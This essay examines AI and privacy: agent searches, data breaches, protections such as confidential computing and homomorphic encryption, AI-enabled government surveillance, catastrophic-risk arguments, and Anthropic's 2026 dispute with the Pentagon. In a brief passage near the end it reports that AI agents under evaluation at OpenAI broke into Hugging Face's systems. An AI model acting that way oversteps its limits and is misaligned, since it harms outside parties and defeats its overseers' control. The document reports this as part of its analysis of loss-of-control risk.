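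A search agent can also find facts that are public but obscure. Mireshghallah and Li describe a query in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in the hidden code of a web page. The name is harmless in itself, but many websites ask for a pet's name when a user has forgotten a password.

### AI and stolen records

Stolen databases are another source of personal information, and AI may be making them more common. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The breaches since April affected a cumulative total of about 260 million people. This is roughly twice Japan's population because many people were victims more than once.

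The rise is too large to dismiss, but AI's part in it is uncertain. *Double Trouble* states that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, but it gives no count of confirmed cases. The number of reports may also overstate the number of attacks, because when hackers break into a company that stores data for other firms, each of those firms may file its own report. For example, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that one attack on a Japanese information service in November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies.

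### Protections for users' data

The simplest protection is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer, so that the provider never receives the data. The International AI Safety Report notes that smaller models can already run this way, but that assistants still send complex tasks to the cloud. A local model also doesn't protect the user if it emails the data to the wrong person.

One compromise is to use a small local model to remove personal details from a message before it goes to a larger model. Mireshghallah and Li describe Rescriber, a browser extension that does this with an eight-billion-parameter model. It can remove a name, but removing the drug use from the question about cannabis would make the question useless.

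Secured cloud deployment relies on encrypted connections, access controls and careful configuration. These measures could have prevented the exposure of DeepSeek's database. However, the operator of an ordinary cloud service can still read the data. Security also does not help when the product itself publishes a conversation, as happened with shared ChatGPT and Grok links.

Confidential computing is meant to keep users' data from the operator as well. The processor encrypts data in memory and gives the user's device a signed statement of which program is running, so the device can refuse to send anything to a program it doesn't recognise. The International AI Safety Report calls this the only "cryptographic" approach usable with large models, citing Nvidia's H100 chips, but adds that it is not a complete solution. Apple introduced a related protection for consumers, Private Cloud Compute,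 in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025.

The guarantee of confidential computing depends on the hardware, which researchers have broken. In October 2025, a team published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected memory of recent Intel and AMD servers that uses equipment costing less than $1,000. It recovered the secret keys that a server uses to prove it is genuine, so an unsafe machine could pass as a safe one. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most hackers lack. The cloud operator does have access, and confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the operator.

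Homomorphic encryption does not require trust in the server's hardware to keep the data secret. It lets a computer calculate with numbers that it cannot read. If E encrypts a number, D decrypts it and ⊕ is a suitable operation on encrypted values, then

D(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b

The server sees only E(a) and E(b), and only the user has the key needed for D. With a similar operation for multiplication, a server can in principle run a whole model on a message it never reads. But a large model performs billions of operations for each word, and each encrypted operation takes far more computation than an ordinary one. The International AI Safety Report says that nobody had scaled such methods to the largest models.

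Data minimisation limits what can leak later, because thieves and courts cannot obtain records that do not exist. Commercial practice has partly moved towards keeping more data. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic extended its retention of consumer chats in September 2025 from 30 days to five years for users who do not opt out of training. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*.

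None of these measures stops inference from public posts, because they protect the person using the AI system. If a stalker pastes a woman's posts into a model, they protect him, not her. If he runs the model on his own laptop, his queries stay private, and no provider can notice the abuse or refuse to help. In 2023, providers seldom refused such requests anyway. Staab and colleagues found that Google's models rejected 10.7% of the requests to profile Reddit users, Anthropic's 2.8%, and Meta's and OpenAI's none. The woman shouldn't have to delete her posts or write less online to be safe, and copies of deleted posts may survive.

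### Has research concentrated on the wrong risk?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorisation and too little to inference and agents. They used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025.

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | 48.4% |
| Direct exposure of users' chats, including cryptographic protections | 43.6% |
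| Attribute inference | 5.8% |
| Leaks through agents and retrieved data | 2.0% |
| Gathering scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% |

Mireshghallah and Li's headline figure is that 92% of the papers fall into the first two categories. The second category covers the exposure of conversations, which happened in most of the incidents above, so the figure does not show that 92% of the papers concern memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li reply that research in the second category mostly develops decentralised or encrypted computing, while companies continue to collect chats centrally under terms that users don't understand. This is a fair criticism of the solutions, but it does not show that researchers have neglected the problem.

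The smallest shares are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 correctly sorted 96% of the 50 papers checked. If its error rate was the same throughout, it misplaced about 53 papers, and the two smallest categories together contain only about 29. The shares also depend on the period covered, which starts in 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT. Few people could have studied leaks through language-model agents that early.

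The argument is nevertheless convincing about where research should move. Luo and colleagues recovered almost no private contact details in their strictest test, whereas GPT-4 could infer many personal attributes from ordinary comments. Inference also works on new text that no model has trained on. Memorisation still deserves study where companies fine-tune models on sensitive records, as Mireshghallah and Li accept.

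Researchers have since begun to fill the gap. In October 2026 alone, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examined how an agent's memory can lead people to reveal more, and *InferPriv* (2026) introduced a test of whether an outsider can guess a sensitive fact from an assistant's reply. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that privacy work still focuses on demonstrating leaks rather than enforcing limits on where data may go.

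## How do privacy and surveillance relate to catastrophic risk?

The privacy section of the International AI Safety Report covers surveillance only briefly. It lists enhanced mass surveillance as one of several topics needing more research, and cites two surveys of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021 and 2022. Both surveys came out before ChatGPT, so their accounts of how governments would use such models could only be predictions. The section also mentions that employers increasingly use general-purpose AI to monitor workplaces, and that video models could monitor people and log their behaviour. It names no government or police force that uses AI to monitor people.

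Governments deserve more attention because they can obtain records on almost everyone and arrest people based on what they find. Some writers on catastrophic risk fear that this power could become impossible to remove, while others think surveillance may be necessary to prevent a disaster.

### What AI changes about surveillance

Governments collected more information than they could read long before language models existed. *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), a court filing by the US civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, cites a 2014 news report that the National Security Agency collected nearly 200 million text messages a day.

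US agencies also buy data. According to the filing, X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their smartphone apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps, and sold the location data to US military customers. A product called Locate X lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and trace where else one of them has been. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought location data from US smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff need only internal approval to search the data.

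Until recently, agencies could use only as much of this material as their staff could read. Suppose each resident of a city of one million produces 10,000 words a day in messages and recorded calls. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so an agency would need about 83,000 analysts to read everything, or one for every twelve residents. At 10 cents per million words, a model could read it all for $1,000 a day. These numbers are invented, but the gap is so large that more careful estimates would lead to the same conclusion.

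AI can also interpret text better than older software. In 2022, the FBI sought a tool that could use word lists or language processing to identify the emotions in social media posts. A word list might flag "I could kill for a coffee" as a threat, while a language model would usually interpret the phrase correctly.

Models can also combine different kinds of records. Purchased location data often has no names, but a phone that is at one address every night and one school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher or pupil who lives at that address. A model can compare this pattern with property records and social media posts to find the person's name.

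ACLU and CDT also describe how US agencies already use AI. The dates in the table are those of the news reports and government documents they cite.

| Agency | Use | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Reviewing social media posts for "alleged terrorist sympathies" | March 2025 |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Finding leads for immigration enforcement | 2025 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Analysing drivers' travel patterns and flagging "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search | November 2025 |
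| Department of Homeland Security | Acquiring tools to search social media and find a person's online accounts | February 2026 |

The ACLU and CDT filing is good evidence that agencies want to automate surveillance, but weaker evidence about general-purpose AI. The two groups wrote it to support one side in a lawsuit, and they rely mostly on other people's reporting. They do not establish which of these programmes use language models, and simpler statistical software can do tasks such as flagging an unusual car journey. Their statement that intelligence agencies are pursuing "ubiquitous AI integration" relies on a government commission's 2021 report, which predates ChatGPT.

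### Could surveillance make a regime permanent?

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue that AI could let a small group lock in its control over society, perhaps permanently. They expect this to result from a combination of surveillance to find opponents before they can organise, persuasive AI to reduce their number, and autonomous weapons to replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Permanent control would be a catastrophe even if few people died, because later generations could not correct the rulers' mistakes. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that locking in any set of values could stop moral progress.

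Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), writing that AI could enable "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression". He warns that a surveillance system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, a possibility that current civil liberties law did not anticipate. He also notes that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to object to unlawful orders. He thinks companies as well as governments could use AI to seize power.

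The argument's main weakness is its claim that surveillance could make a regime permanent. Surveillance helps protect a regime from rebellion, but regimes also fall because they lose wars, run out of money or split over who should rule next. The officials who run the surveillance system are also well placed to stage a coup. A ruler could use AI to watch them too, but would then depend on whoever maintains the AI.

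A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year will last 20 years on average. If surveillance reduces that chance to 1%, the average rises to 100 years, which would be terrible for the people living under it but is far from permanent. Even at 0.1% a year, the regime has only a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. The case that AI could greatly prolong repression is therefore considerably stronger than the case that it could make repression permanent.

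*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a different step. Amodei cites China's surveillance state as a reason for the United States to stay ahead in AI, but concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. Repression at home does not by itself make a country a threat to others. For the harm to become global, a repressive state would have to conquer other countries, or many governments would have to adopt the same methods. The second seems easier, because a government can buy surveillance software without fighting a war.

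### Could smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from a slower, accumulative one. In the accumulative type, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Surveillance is one of these harms, along with manipulation, security threats, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

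These harms can reinforce each other. For example, stolen personal data makes scams more convincing, so people come to distrust genuine messages from their bank or government. Sources who expect to be watched stop talking to journalists, which keeps officials' mistakes hidden longer. If an attack later shuts down the power grid, many people may no longer believe the government's instructions.

However, societies also repair harm. A scandal can lead to a new law, and a company that loses its customers' data may improve its security. Kasirzadeh's argument requires harm to accumulate faster than society repairs it, and nobody has measured either rate. It is also unclear how much damage institutions can take before they fail, so the argument is hard to test and could make almost any harm look like a step towards catastrophe.

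The trade in personal data is some evidence that harms can persist after officials know about them, though it is far from evidence of collapse. A panel advising the US director of national intelligence warned in January 2022 that commercially available data could be misused to pry into private lives. More than four years later, Amodei was still calling for a law to stop the government from buying such data for bulk analysis.

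### Could surveillance prevent a catastrophe?

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials, a few people would probably do so, and punishing them afterwards would come too late to prevent the destruction.

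Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology might survive only if governments could stop almost everyone from using it. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. No state could hire enough people to watch everyone all day, so the scheme depends on AI having made recordings cheaper to interpret.

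He does not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that a government could abuse it. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that governments, fearing that terrorists will misuse AI, may introduce intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted few. This could lead to another catastrophe, an entrenched totalitarian regime.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 80 of the world's eight billion people are planning a catastrophic attack, and software wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent people. It would flag about eight million innocent people, or 100,000 for each attacker. Officers would have to investigate everyone flagged, probably with more intrusive surveillance.

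A regulator could avoid some of these problems by monitoring AI chips instead of the public, since training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips. A chip could produce a signed record of how much computation it had performed without revealing the data or the model. According to the International AI Safety Report, hardware mechanisms could help regulators monitor AI and verify international agreements, but reliable ones did not yet exist. TEE.fail, an attack on protected hardware that requires physical access, suggests why they are difficult to build, since the company under inspection would usually have that access to its own chips.

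Chip monitoring protects privacy only while dangerous models need large data centres. If an ordinary laptop could run one, a regulator would have to monitor people's laptops, which would raise much of the same privacy problem as Bostrom's panopticon.

The report mentions the same conflict when it warns that the need to tell humans from AI online could lead to mass identification. It cites work on personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024 to avoid this. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential. The person can prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their identity, and two websites cannot tell that the same person is using both.

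The credential would let a forum limit each person to one account without learning anyone's name. But people could sell or lend their credentials, and an issuer could refuse to give one to a political opponent. Websites might also ask for a name anyway, and only law or competition can make them accept the anonymous credential instead.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over who should limit government surveillance led to a lawsuit. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the US military, including on classified networks, under contracts that did not cover mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, the Pentagon requested unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

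The company refused to remove the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explains that the company supports lawful foreign intelligence work but regards mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

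A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The government holds that control over military operations belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a company may decline military business but should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

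Both sides say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans, but they disagree about whether existing law already prevents it. If the Pentagon buys location data on millions of Americans and has a model analyse it, Amodei would call this mass surveillance. It may be legal, though, so a promise to obey the law might not rule it out.

The government reasonably argues that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates. But Congress has not closed the gap in the law, so this argument supports passing a new law more than it supports trusting the department. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), published by a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that people's privacy should not depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company.

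Anthropic's limits also cover only some of the uses that worry critics. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Claude reaches classified networks partly through Palantir, a software company whose products ICE uses to track down migrants. According to the article, this does not fundamentally contradict Anthropic's limits, but the company's products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

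After the refusal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from military contracts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

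On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

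Neither ruling decides whether the government may use AI to analyse the data it buys. According to EFF, the San Francisco judge also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could buy a model from a company with fewer objections. The case matters for the argument about permanent regimes, which assumes that people can still refuse to take part in repression. Anthropic did refuse, and the government tried to exclude it from military work.

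### Why the 2026 edition left privacy out

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's refusal. It covers only "emerging risks", defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapter on systemic risks has two sections, on labour markets and on human autonomy. According to a footnote, the broader 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

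Bengio, who chaired both editions, writes that the change followed extensive consultation. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because much there is uncertain. In support of the change, the edition also cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. The declaration emphasised particular risks at the frontier, such as misuse and loss of control, and separately recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The writers wanted to complement other assessments of these broader effects, including the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

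The 2026 edition has no section on privacy or surveillance, but it still covers some privacy harms under other headings. It discusses AI-generated content used for blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, as well as cyberattacks, which are a common way to steal personal records. In a foreword, an Indian government minister lists concentration of power among the challenges the edition reviews, but that topic has no section either.

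When the 2026 edition referred readers to the UN panel, the panel had not yet published a report. The General Assembly established the panel of 40 experts in August 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026 and covers seven domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Surveillance would fit best under "human rights, information and democracy", but none of the seven domains has privacy in its title.

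The panel's first thematic brief was about loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief in September, after AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The topic was urgent, but the International AI Safety Report already has a section on it, so the panel's most detailed work so far overlaps with that report instead of filling its gap on privacy.

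There are good reasons for a narrower scope. Many countries already have privacy laws and regulators, while few institutions study the loss of control over AI. Much of the evidence on privacy has little to do with the most advanced models. Researchers extracted personal data from a model as old and small as GPT-2, and DeepSeek's exposed database would have leaked its contents however capable the company's models were. A report that covers every effect of AI is also likely to treat some of them superficially, as the 2025 edition did with surveillance.

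These reasons apply to some privacy risks more than others. How well a model can infer personal facts or identify anonymous writers depends on its capabilities. Lermen and colleagues, for example, matched far more pseudonymous accounts when they used language models than when they did not. These risks fit the 2026 definition of an emerging risk at least as well as labour market disruption does.

Leaving out inference and state surveillance also separates privacy from risks that the 2026 edition still covers, including manipulation and fraud. A criminal who knows about someone's debts or illness can deceive them more easily. The narrower scope is therefore reasonable for memorised training data and ordinary security failures, but hard to justify for inference and state surveillance. The report could have included these two topics under malicious use without restoring the whole privacy section.
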